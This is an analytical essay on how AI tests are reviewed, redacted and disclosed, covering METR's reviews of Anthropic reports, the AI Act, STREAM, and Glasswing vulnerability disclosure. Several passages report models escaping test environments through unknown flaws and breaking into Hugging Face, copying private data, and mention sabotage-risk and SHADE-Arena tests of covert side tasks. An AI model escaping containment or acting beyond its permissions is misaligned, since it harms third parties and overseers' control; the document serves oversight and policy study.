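METR's other recent work for Anthropic gives some idea of what readers can expect. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

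METR had much more access when it studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help Anthropic's competitors. METR was allowed to disclose the removals, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

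So an investigator with more access may publish a report that is harder for outsiders to check. Access is still worth having, because METR at least has seen the evidence, and an open statement about redactions lets readers judge how much they are taking on trust. The findings on the incidents could also be redacted, in their case because the transcripts contain details about the victims and about attacks that worked.

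All three organisations chose METR, which also evaluates OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release and tests their monitoring, so its staff know these systems well. But METR needs the companies' permission to access them, which is an awkward position for an investigator. Küsters compares this with aviation, where independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as certified aircraft and don't need an invitation.

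### Shared contractors and attacks on evaluators

Testing firms and independent evaluators often serve several developers, so their mistakes can spread along with their expertise. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests from one contractor. A contractor that supplied the same faulty environment to several developers would expose all of them.

Working with a contractor also makes it easier for each side to assume that the other has checked something. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the machines were online, and Anthropic acknowledges that both could have reviewed the transcripts or network records more thoroughly. It says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. This seems sensible, because a developer decides who gets its unreleased models and on what conditions.

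Anthropic's rules cover only tests of Anthropic's models, so a contractor with several customers may have to follow several sets of rules. Anthropic plans to keep refining its rules with its partners and is preparing similar ones for partners who have access to Mythos 5 without its safeguards against hacking.

Evaluators are also targets for attackers, because they may have access to unreleased models, versions without safeguards and confidential transcripts, and they are usually much smaller than the developers. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys earlier in the year and had later probed its public systems methodically. The key only gave access to public models, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. The theft of a key to a model with reduced safeguards would have been far more serious. A developer's security therefore depends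 partly on the security of every organisation it lets test its models.

### Who is legally responsible

Someone who broke into Hugging Face by hand would probably face criminal charges, but it's less clear how the law applies to a company whose model does it during a test. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, points out that the crime is *knowingly* hacking a system, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. A civil claim for carelessness would not usually require intent, and the warnings OpenAI missed could matter there. But Hugging Face has not publicly pursued such a claim, and it worked with OpenAI on the repairs, as Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, observes.

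The European Commission has been the most active regulator so far. Its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 9 October the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

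OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Commission asks developers, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

The European Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that these could start in December 2026 or be delayed until January. The Commission wants to know more about the break-ins, including whether they affected any organisations based in the EU. It has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies. A company that broke the rules could be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales.

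Whether the Act covers these tests at all is disputed. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the case as the first real test of that question. The argument against coverage is based on several parts of the text:

- Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market.
- The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses only for such work.
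- The duty to report serious incidents, in Article 55(1)(c), falls on companies whose models are already on the market.

Küsters concludes that the attack on Hugging Face probably falls outside the reporting rules, because an unreleased model carried it out during an internal test. He calls the gap structural, since developers run their most demanding tests before release. Huxiu's commentary reaches a similar view and attributes the gap to lawmakers writing the rules with finished products in mind.

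The people who spoke to Bloomberg said that, even with the exemption, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. The Commission would then be examining how a company manages the risks of its work, and the break-in would be evidence of bad management. The lawyers Constantin cites doubt that the Act applies that broadly.

The exemption also looks less complete for OpenAI than Küsters suggests. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and OpenAI reports that some of them copied private data from Hugging Face into a public collection. A test of a released model is hard to describe as pre-release testing. OpenAI could reply that the tested version lacked the usual safeguards and was not the product it sells, and no court has decided the point.

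OpenAI notified the EU of the attack under the Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, but this doesn't settle whether it had to. Küsters wants the Commission to say, either in guidance or through a separate procedure, how companies should report serious incidents in tests before release. Otherwise the public will hear of the next incident only if the company chooses to disclose it.

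Some American state laws cover slightly more of the development process. Huxiu notes that California includes retraining when it calculates whether a model used enough computing power to fall under its law, and that a new Illinois law names development as well as release. The main disclosure duties still begin when a company puts a model into use. Before that, the state laws affect testing mostly by requiring assessments of internal use and yearly outside audits, which could easily come months after a test had gone wrong.

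## Deciding what to publish and who may see it

Most tests end without an incident, and the developer must then decide what to publish. Readers need detail to judge whether a test was any good, but some of that detail would also help an attacker. The developer can usually publish some of what a test produces and withhold the rest, because some kinds of material are far more dangerous than others.

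### What each product of a test gives away

Test questions can be hazardous even without their answers. A good question about hazardous work identifies a problem an attacker would have to solve, so a whole set amounts to a list of such problems, and the answers provide the solutions. When graders mark written plans, the rubric may be the most sensitive document, because it lists what a workable plan needs and which mistakes would ruin it.

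Transcripts are hard to make safe because nobody can predict what a model will write. A transcript of a successful run shows how to do the dangerous task, and one of a failed run may help someone else avoid the same mistake. Some runs are also far too long for a person to screen line by line. Publishing only short extracts is one way to limit the risk. Lucas Sato of METR says that a public report on an OpenAI model left out some longer extracts from a model's reasoning, along with other material, and that none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions.

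Elicitation methods carry a broader hazard than any single answer, because a good method may work on many dangerous tasks. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these methods from warnings, which a company or country may want to share even with competitors. If it discovers that a new system could help criminals worldwide, for example, a warning lets everybody prepare. But methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities, as opposed to just testing for them, could be too sensitive to share. Drawing out abilities and testing for them are hard to separate in practice, because testers who want to know the most a model can do have to draw out as much as they can.

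Even a score published without other details can show an attacker which model to use. How much this helps depends on what the score measures. A ranking by ability adds little, because anyone can guess that the newest and strongest model is probably the best at biology too. A ranking of how often models answer dangerous questions with their safeguards on would help more, because an attacker would otherwise have to try the models one by one and might get caught.

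Conclusions can be hazardous too. Stating that a model gives significant help with a weapon is what Bostrom calls an idea hazard, and naming the stage of the attack where the model helps most would be more dangerous. But governments and the public need the overall conclusion more than anything else in the report, so keeping it secret would defeat much of the purpose of testing.

| Product | What an attacker could learn | A way of handling it |
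|---|---|---|
| Questions | Which problems matter | Keep the set private and publish a redacted example |
| Answers and rubrics | How to solve the problems | Withhold them |
| Transcripts | What worked and what failed | Publish short extracts and show the rest to chosen reviewers |
| Elicitation methods | How to get more out of a model | Describe them in general terms |
| Scores | Which model to use | Publish most of them |
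| Conclusions | Whether a model is worth using, and for what | Publish them without naming specific steps |

### The STREAM reporting standard

Developers publish most of their results in model reports, which usually accompany a release and vary widely in how much they disclose. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, with 28 criteria in six categories. They include people from METR and SecureBio, and consulted 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

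| Category | Criteria | An example of what a report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | What kind of attacker and which ability the test concerns |
| Construction and grading | 9 | How many questions the test has and who wrote the marking scheme |
| Elicitation | 3 | Which safeguards were on, and how testers tried to get the best from the model |
| Model performance | 3 | The average or best score, with a margin of error |
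| Baseline | 5 | How well people did on the same test |
| Interpretation | 5 | What evidence would have changed the conclusion |

No test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives. For example, the criteria for human graders don't apply to a test that a model grades. A report gets nothing, half a point or a full point on each criterion. To get half a point for describing its human baseline, it has to give the number of people and their qualifications. For the full point, it also has to explain how the developer recruited them.

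One of the most useful criteria to publish is how a score will be interpreted. For example, a developer might register in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that its model can't troubleshoot laboratory work like an expert, while a higher score would only call for more testing. A developer that has published such a threshold can't easily move it after an awkward result. It would also be less likely to publish a threshold that nobody can interpret, like the one Ho and Berg criticised in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.

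The standard lets developers protect sensitive details by blacking out parts of the example question that each test summary must include. In McCaslin and colleagues' sample, the pathogen's name and the laboratory steps are missing, and about 1,000 words are cut from the answer. Readers can still see what kind of task it was, how detailed the answer was, and that the question was of roughly average difficulty for the test.

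Developers can also leave sensitive material out of the report altogether without losing points, as long as they show it to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and include that party's statement. McCaslin and colleagues suggest this for material such as methods of getting past a model's safeguards.

This seems a sensible compromise, because most of what a reader needs to spot a weak test isn't hazardous. The number of questions, the graders' qualifications and the number of runs would give an attacker almost no help, so the risk of misuse is a poor reason to withhold them.

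STREAM measures only the quality of reporting. A developer could describe a bad test perfectly and get full marks, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. The first version covers only benchmarks, apart from some preliminary advice on uplift studies. This limitation matters more now that many benchmarks are too easy for the strongest models.

### Reviewers who see the unredacted version

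The value of an outsider's statement about withheld material depends on the outsider's access and independence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) shows in detail how such a review can work. Anthropic had assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, for example by sabotaging safety research. It published the assessment with five passages removed and gave METR the full version.

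METR considered what kind of material Anthropic had removed from the report and whether the stated reasons were right. It also asked whether the cuts fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether the missing text mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report. Anthropic said four of the cuts protected intellectual property and one protected public safety. METR accepted all five, though it thought Anthropic could have published some of one passage with little downside.

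Most of the cuts therefore protected Anthropic's business. That doesn't make them improper, but a reader who sees a gap in a safety report may assume it hides something dangerous. Labels like Anthropic's correct that impression, and a reviewer who has seen the missing text can say whether the labels are accurate.

The redactions mattered less than the published reasoning. METR rated 15 claims in the report and found significant problems with the analysis behind eight, but it never rated the information supporting a claim as insufficient. One of its main objections was that Anthropic had relied mostly on a small survey of its own employees to show the limits of what the model could do by itself. METR still agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible.

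Some of what METR learned was in neither version of the report. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions privately. In one answer, it disclosed methodological problems in its experiments with SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task unnoticed, and said that Opus 4.6 was probably less capable than reported. This was slightly reassuring about the model, but it made METR more likely to suspect undiscovered problems in Anthropic's other experiments. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have included such facts in the report. So the number of redactions is a poor guide to how much a public report leaves out.

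METR has reviewed other Anthropic reports in the same way. METR (2025) saw both versions of an earlier sabotage report and found the redactions justified on balance. METR (2026) was more critical of Anthropic's assessment of the risk that a model could automate research and development. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low for Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but thought the report didn't provide enough evidence to show this.

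METR agreed partly because, after the release, nobody had publicly reported Opus 4.6 automating research in an important field. METR was also more confident in the sabotage review because people had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. A developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't have this evidence, so an outside reviewer might be less willing to agree at that stage.

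Reviewers may also hold back criticism to keep a company's cooperation. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The companies had no right to approve the published report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But each company could remove non-public information about itself, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the removal highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also drop out without the public knowing, until it had approved what METR could disclose about it.

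METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected how it designed the process and how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but its agreement with a company is still weaker evidence than agreement from a reviewer the company could not turn away.

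Reviewers must also protect the secrets they receive. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. Staff refer to unreleased models by animal codenames, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers working on an evaluation can see what the model writes. Staff also have to be careful about saying they *don't* have access to a model, because a few such denials could reveal which one they do have.

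### How much access an evaluator needs

Reviewers need documents to check a company's report and access to its model to test it independently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposes three levels of access.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send requests and read the answers | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
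| AL2, "grey-box" | See some of the model's internal workings | Substantial | A model with a significant jump in ability |
| AL3, "white-box" | See all the internal workings and retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a test that will decide a release |

The levels are meant to clarify the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without explaining what that means in practice. The code's three standards of appropriateness are "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes, and the proposal matches one level to each. It treats time separately, because even full access is of little use to an evaluator with only a few days. AISI and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

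Evaluators with more access are less likely to miss or exaggerate a dangerous ability, but they pose a greater risk if they leak information or are dishonest. Someone who can retrain a model and examine its filters may learn how to get past those filters. Evaluators who work for several developers may also reveal one company's secrets to another without meaning to.

The proposal describes leaks of company secrets as unlikely and recommends controls common in other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each person's role requires, and rooms where people can read documents but not take them away. These controls work well for files but do less to stop evaluators from disclosing what they remember. The main protection against that is a signed agreement.

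Song and colleagues describe an ideal arrangement in which the evaluator cannot directly see the model's parameters and the developer cannot see exactly which tests the evaluator runs. Hiding the tests makes the result more trustworthy, because a developer that doesn't know the questions can't train its model to answer them. The engineering is unfinished, though. One promising tool, the secure enclave (a sealed area of a computer that protects both sides' data), still requires everyone involved to be online at the same time.

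### The bird-flu papers

Biologists argued publicly over redaction in 2011 and 2012, when there was no system for graded access. Two research teams had produced forms of bird flu that could spread between mammals and had submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December 2011 an American government advisory board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let somebody repeat the work. Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* calls this unprecedented and reports criticism from all sides.

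The plan was to let selected researchers and health officials see the full papers. Both journals agreed in principle, if the American government created a way to do this. In February 2012 the World Health Organization convened 22 experts, most of them flu researchers. Butler reports in *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* that they judged the idea impractical and favoured publishing the papers in full. Many people in the field had read the papers by then. The biodefence expert Richard Ebright thought that restricting them would achieve little, and that stricter safety rules for the laboratories were much more urgent.

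The board changed its advice in March. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish one of the revised papers in full and a vote of 12 to 6 to publish the other after further changes. The majority thought the revised papers would not directly enable misuse in the near term and could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. It also feared that withholding them would damage international cooperation against pandemics. The six dissenters thought the second paper would directly enable misuse and that the health benefits were unlikely to come soon. The Scientist reported that the American government accepted the new advice.

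This reversal doesn't prove the original advice was wrong, because the board was now judging revised papers and using new information that was not public. The board still wanted the researchers to leave out anything that would let somebody build the most dangerous version of the virus.

The end of a project is a bad time to start restricting information, because colleagues may already have copies. The board also urged researchers to identify such problems early. Both the majority and the minority saw a critical need for a secure way to share sensitive results with people who had a legitimate use for them.

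The comparison with AI has limits. The flu researchers wanted to publish and a government board tried to restrict them, whereas AI developers often have commercial reasons not to publish. A safety argument for secrecy deserves more suspicion when the person making it would benefit from secrecy anyway.

### Microsoft's protein study

Thirteen years later, a team led by Microsoft did set up a system of graded access. In 2023 the team had found that AI tools could redesign toxins so that the software DNA suppliers use to screen orders missed most of them. The team made none of the redesigned proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic. When the researchers brought their paper to a workshop, a biosecurity official from the National Security Council told them they probably shouldn't distribute it.

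Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how the team then worked confidentially with suppliers and others for ten months, testing the software and developing fixes. The team published nothing until suppliers had widely adopted the fixes. Even then, a full account of the methods could have helped somebody look for another weakness. The team consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts, some of whom wanted full openness while others urged restraint.

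*Science* rejected the first version of the paper because it was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025). Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was not surprised, since the team was trying to stop malicious people from reproducing it. The team needed a way to let only some readers reproduce the work.

When *Science* published the study in October 2025, the sensitive data and code went to a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). IBBIS keeps the material in tiers by how hazardous it is. Researchers who want access must give their identity, affiliation and reason, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Approved researchers sign an agreement that includes a confidentiality duty.

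The arrangement also allows restrictions to be lifted once a risk has passed, and lets another organisation take over if IBBIS can't continue. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the arrangement permanently. As far as Microsoft knows, no leading scientific journal had formally endorsed such a system before.

A sceptic can apply to IBBIS for the data instead of asking Microsoft, which is the main advantage over letting a company choose its reviewers. But the committee must still decide who counts as a legitimate researcher, which could be hard on critics who don't belong to an established institution. Once somebody has the data, little more than a signed agreement prevents it from spreading. The tiers also can't keep the general idea secret, since anyone can read that AI-designed proteins once got past the checks.

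AI developers could use a similar arrangement for question sets and transcripts. It would probably work better for questions, because transcripts may contain company secrets and details about third parties. Slow approval would also be a problem. If a committee took months to approve a request, a newer model might replace the one researchers wanted to study before they got access.

### Secrecy against scrutiny

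The strongest argument for secrecy is that publication can't be undone. When nobody is sure how dangerous a document is, a developer can keep it secret and still publish it later. Secrecy also keeps the test itself useful, as Song and colleagues point out.

The argument for openness is that tests are often wrong, and outsiders find mistakes that insiders miss. Rodriguez and colleagues, for example, needed the participants' conversations and notebooks to reassess Active Site's trial. Outsiders also need to know about changes to a familiar test, or they may misinterpret its scores. McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI changed part of LAB-Bench from multiple-choice to written answers.

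Secrecy can also hide dishonesty. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. They don't accuse AI developers of anything similar, but a developer whose tests nobody else can check is asking for a great deal of trust. Exaggerated results matter too, because they could lead a government to restrict a useful model for no good reason.

Secrecy keeps fewer options open than it seems to, because people make irreversible decisions while they wait. If a weak secret test persuades a developer to release a downloadable model, that release is as permanent as any publication. The developer would have avoided an information hazard but taken a larger risk by releasing the model.

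In 2012 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity supported unrestricted publication unless the information could be directly misused to cause significant harm in the near term, or posed a risk too great for any benefit to justify. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to withhold information, which seems right for most of a model report. The standard would clearly favour publishing sample sizes, error margins and grading methods, and withholding the answers to questions about weapons.

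Elicitation methods are the difficult case. Readers who don't know how hard the testers tried can't tell whether a low score means that a model is safe. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that better techniques can raise a model's performance enough to rival much larger models. An attacker might therefore gain a lot from a full description. The best option is probably to show the methods to an independent reviewer. The developer can still publish how many hours the testers spent and what kinds of tools they gave the model.

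Developers could also publish more after a delay. An attacker learns very little from the score of a model that nobody uses any more, and old elicitation methods may lose their value as models change. But questions about dangerous pathogens don't become harmless in the same way, so testers may have to keep some secret for decades.

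## Handling real security flaws that a test uncovers

Testers can keep a dangerous question secret for decades, but not a flaw in software that people are using. The users stay exposed until somebody fixes the flaw, and an attacker may find it first.

Most hacking tests avoid this problem. A model that breaks into a fictional company on a cyber range uses weaknesses that the testers chose, and CyberGym and ExploitGym use flaws that were already public. But when a model successfully attacks the current version of a real program, it has discovered a flaw that exists on every computer running that version. The testers' notes would then help anyone who wanted to attack those computers. Testers can also uncover such flaws by accident, as OpenAI did when its agents escaped through previously unknown ones.

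Current software is an attractive test because older tests are getting easy. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), models found under 20% of CyberGym's flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. A previously unknown flaw also can't be in a model's training data, so finding one is better evidence of skill.

### Coordinated disclosure step by step

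The usual way to handle a real flaw is coordinated disclosure:

1. The finder checks that the flaw is real, normally by reproducing it, and judges how serious it is.
2. The finder privately tells whoever looks after the software. For open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, these people are called maintainers and are often volunteers.
3. The maintainers write and test a fix, called a patch, while both sides keep quiet.
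4. The maintainers release the patch and users install it.
5. The finder publishes the details, so that other people can learn from the mistake and check the repair.

By long-standing convention, whoever finds a flaw publishes it 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one is released sooner, as Anthropic explains in an early report on its own findings. The deadline pressures companies that would otherwise put off the repair. The wait after a patch gives users time to install it before the flaw becomes public.

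Anthropic will shorten its deadlines for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. The table gives the main rules in Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

| Situation | What Anthropic aims to do |
|---|---|
| Critical or high severity | Publish after 30 days, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner |
| Lower severity | The same, but after 45 days |
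| Attackers are already using the flaw | Allow 7 days for a patch or a temporary defence |
| Maintainers are close to a fix at the deadline | Allow up to 14 more days (7 if attackers are using the flaw) |
| No reply within 15 days | Bring in an outside coordinator, and publish at the deadline |
| A patch is out | Wait about 30 more days before giving full technical details |

Shorter deadlines make sense if other people are searching the same software with similar models, because flaws are then less likely to stay secret. But they are hard on maintainers. According to a Glasswing update quoted by the blogger skybrian, some had already asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. The update gives two weeks as the average time to patch a serious flaw, well under 30 days, but maintainers had by then patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported.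 If the average covers only those 75, it leaves out the slowest repairs.

Anthropic itself has not always published on time. In June 2026 the security firm VulnCheck counted ten findings that Anthropic still had not disclosed after the 90-day deadline. Waiting may have been the kinder choice if no patch existed, but a deadline puts little pressure on anyone if the finder quietly ignores it.

### Project Glasswing

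Project Glasswing is the largest public test of coordinated disclosure for flaws found by AI. Anthropic launched it in April 2026 to let selected companies and open-source projects search important software with its Mythos models. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can follow only the open-source part, because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own products without telling anyone.

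For that part, Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals on a dashboard. These are the figures for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

A shortage of people slows the work at several stages. The outside firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the possible flaws. Of the 6,009 flaws they confirmed, only 1,862 had gone to maintainers after that review. Some of the others were duplicates, but Anthropic says it is also holding back confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity to report them.

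The other 3,225 reports went to maintainers without the same independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. Anthropic promises in its policy that a human researcher has generally confirmed each finding, so it is uncomfortable that nearly two thirds of the reports were sent without outside review.

Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports a less favorable count by VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity. He counted 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Another 193 were waiting to be reported, 1,654 were duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn 419.

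Anthropic counts 629 reported flaws for which maintainers have released a patch, about 12% of all the flaws it reported. Only 217 of those 629 have the status "fixed" in the ledger, so both figures are correct. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) instead compares the 217 with all 37,966 possible flaws, which gives less than 1%. That comparison is unfair to the maintainers, who have never seen most of those flaws.

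The trend also depends on which count is used. VulnCheck found only 15 new fixes between early September and early November. Anthropic's wider count of patched flaws, which Garrity (2026) quoted as 421 in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, rose by 208 over roughly the same two months. Even at this faster rate, maintainers would need more than three years to patch the 4,458 reported flaws that remain. This estimate is rough because many of the reports are recent and some will turn out to be wrong.

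The share of reports that are wrong is disputed. Anthropic found that 94.2% were real flaws, but that figure covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed, and it includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. The results were much worse for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Its maintainers had rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being security flaws and confirmed six as low-severity, and nine were still pending. Curl is only one project, so its results don't establish the overall error rate, but they show how much work a bad batch creates. Claude also rates flaws as more serious than maintainers do. Among the flaws for which Garrity could compare ratings, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

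Cornelißen notes that VulnCheck sells data about security flaws, which may explain its tone, but its conclusion that checking is shifting onto maintainers still seems right. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public because it was receiving so many, so those flaws no longer go through the private stage of coordinated disclosure.

### Fingerprints of findings that are still secret

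When a company keeps thousands of findings secret, outsiders have to take its word that they exist. Anthropic partly addresses this by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint, or *hash*, for each finding in its ledger, which had 7,349 entries in November.

A hash is a string of characters that a computer calculates from a document. The same document always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from the string, or to write a second document with the same string. The document's owner can therefore publish the hash while keeping the document private, and reveal the document later.

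For instance, someone who has worked out the ending of a detective serial could write it down and publish only a hash of the text. After the last episode, they publish the text. Anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed since the hash was published.

Each of Anthropic's documents contains the project's name, a description of the flaw and the steps for reproducing it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) sets out what the public sees at each stage. Before the maintainers hear of the flaw, an entry shows only the hash and a date. Once Anthropic has sent them the report, the entry also shows its status and severity, and the project's name appears when the disclosure period ends. Anthropic then normally publishes the original document, so that readers can check it against the hash. VulnCheck's description of all 7,349 findings as "made public" is therefore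 misleading, since most of the documents are still unpublished.

A matching hash proves that Anthropic had written exactly this text by the time the hash appeared. It doesn't prove that the flaw was real, that a Claude model found it, or that nobody else had found it earlier. The date beside the hash comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic calculated the hash, so a sceptic should rely on the day the entry first appeared online. That day may be weeks after the listed date, because Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional large batches.

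A finder could also use hashes to look better than it is, by publishing thousands of guesses and later revealing only the good ones. Anthropic guards against this by never removing a hash, so outsiders can at least count the entries it withdrew, though they can't read those it withdrew before revealing them.

### The PHP leak

Coordinated disclosure relies on everyone who knows about a flaw keeping quiet until the patch is ready. This failed in October 2026 for PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), security researchers using OpenAI and Google models in their audits had found two critical flaws and reported them to PHP's developers, who scheduled the patches for 21 October.

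*Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reported that news of the flaws got out one day before the patch was due. For that day, attackers had a reason to look for the flaws, and website owners had no official patch to install. Some owners took their sites offline, according to posts collected in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026).

The patches came out on the planned day, but many owners weren't ready for them. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes people spending the day finding out whether they used PHP, where to get the patch and how to check that it had worked. Attackers became much more active shortly after the release. Five days later, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found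 no reports of mass break-ins.

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October, four days before the patches and about three days before the leak. Somebody had either heard early or found a flaw independently, so even perfect secrecy about the schedule would have left websites exposed. Both explanations are reasons for a shorter private stage, because each extra day gives word more time to spread and other people more time to find the same flaw.

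### Weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet

The hardest case so far came from testing models before release. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography (mathematical methods) now used to keep online data private and prove who sent it. The companies announced this in a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December.

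Coordinated disclosure works poorly for such a discovery. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so there is no single maintainer to tell and no patch to write. Everyone who uses an affected method has to replace it, which can take years, and the finder can't tell them all privately.

The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and advises on protecting American ones, urged the country's most sensitive networks to switch immediately to newer "post-quantum" methods. The companies say the weaknesses don't affect these methods, which use different mathematics. Both companies are bringing their own switch forward to the first half of 2027.

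The companies did not name the affected methods, and they are withholding how and exactly when they found the weaknesses. The statement also doesn't include a hash of the findings, which would have revealed almost nothing and let outsiders check later what the companies knew by 5 December.

Outsiders do have some confirmation of the discovery. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, called it new and valid but not an immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). The American warnings were less consistent. Three agencies said in a joint notice that there was no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA described "a significant threat" in its own notice that day (The Rupture Brief, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always*). VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret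 scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

Withholding the details seems right here. Defenders lose little by it, because the remedy is to move to the new standards whichever method is weak, but an attacker who knew where to look would save a great deal of work. Anthropic made the opposite choice in July, when it published attacks on a proposed signature method and on a simplified version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

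Telling one government first is harder to judge. The NSA has the expertise to check such a finding, but it could also use the weakness to read other people's messages before they switch away from the flawed system. Its public warning suggests that it at least partly put defence first this time.

### The request to pause

*The New York Times* reported that the NSA had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. Neither the companies nor the NSA had confirmed or denied this at the time (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei reports that one fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work.

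Reuters later reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused. Its sources said Anthropic paused in October and Google in November (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*). VandeHei thought it unclear whether every company had complied, and the joint statement doesn't mention a pause. The NSA is now considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive code-breaking work, limit what commercial users can do and let the agency see important findings first. Industry figures and independent experts argue that such controls would harm national security (Geller, 2026, *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*).

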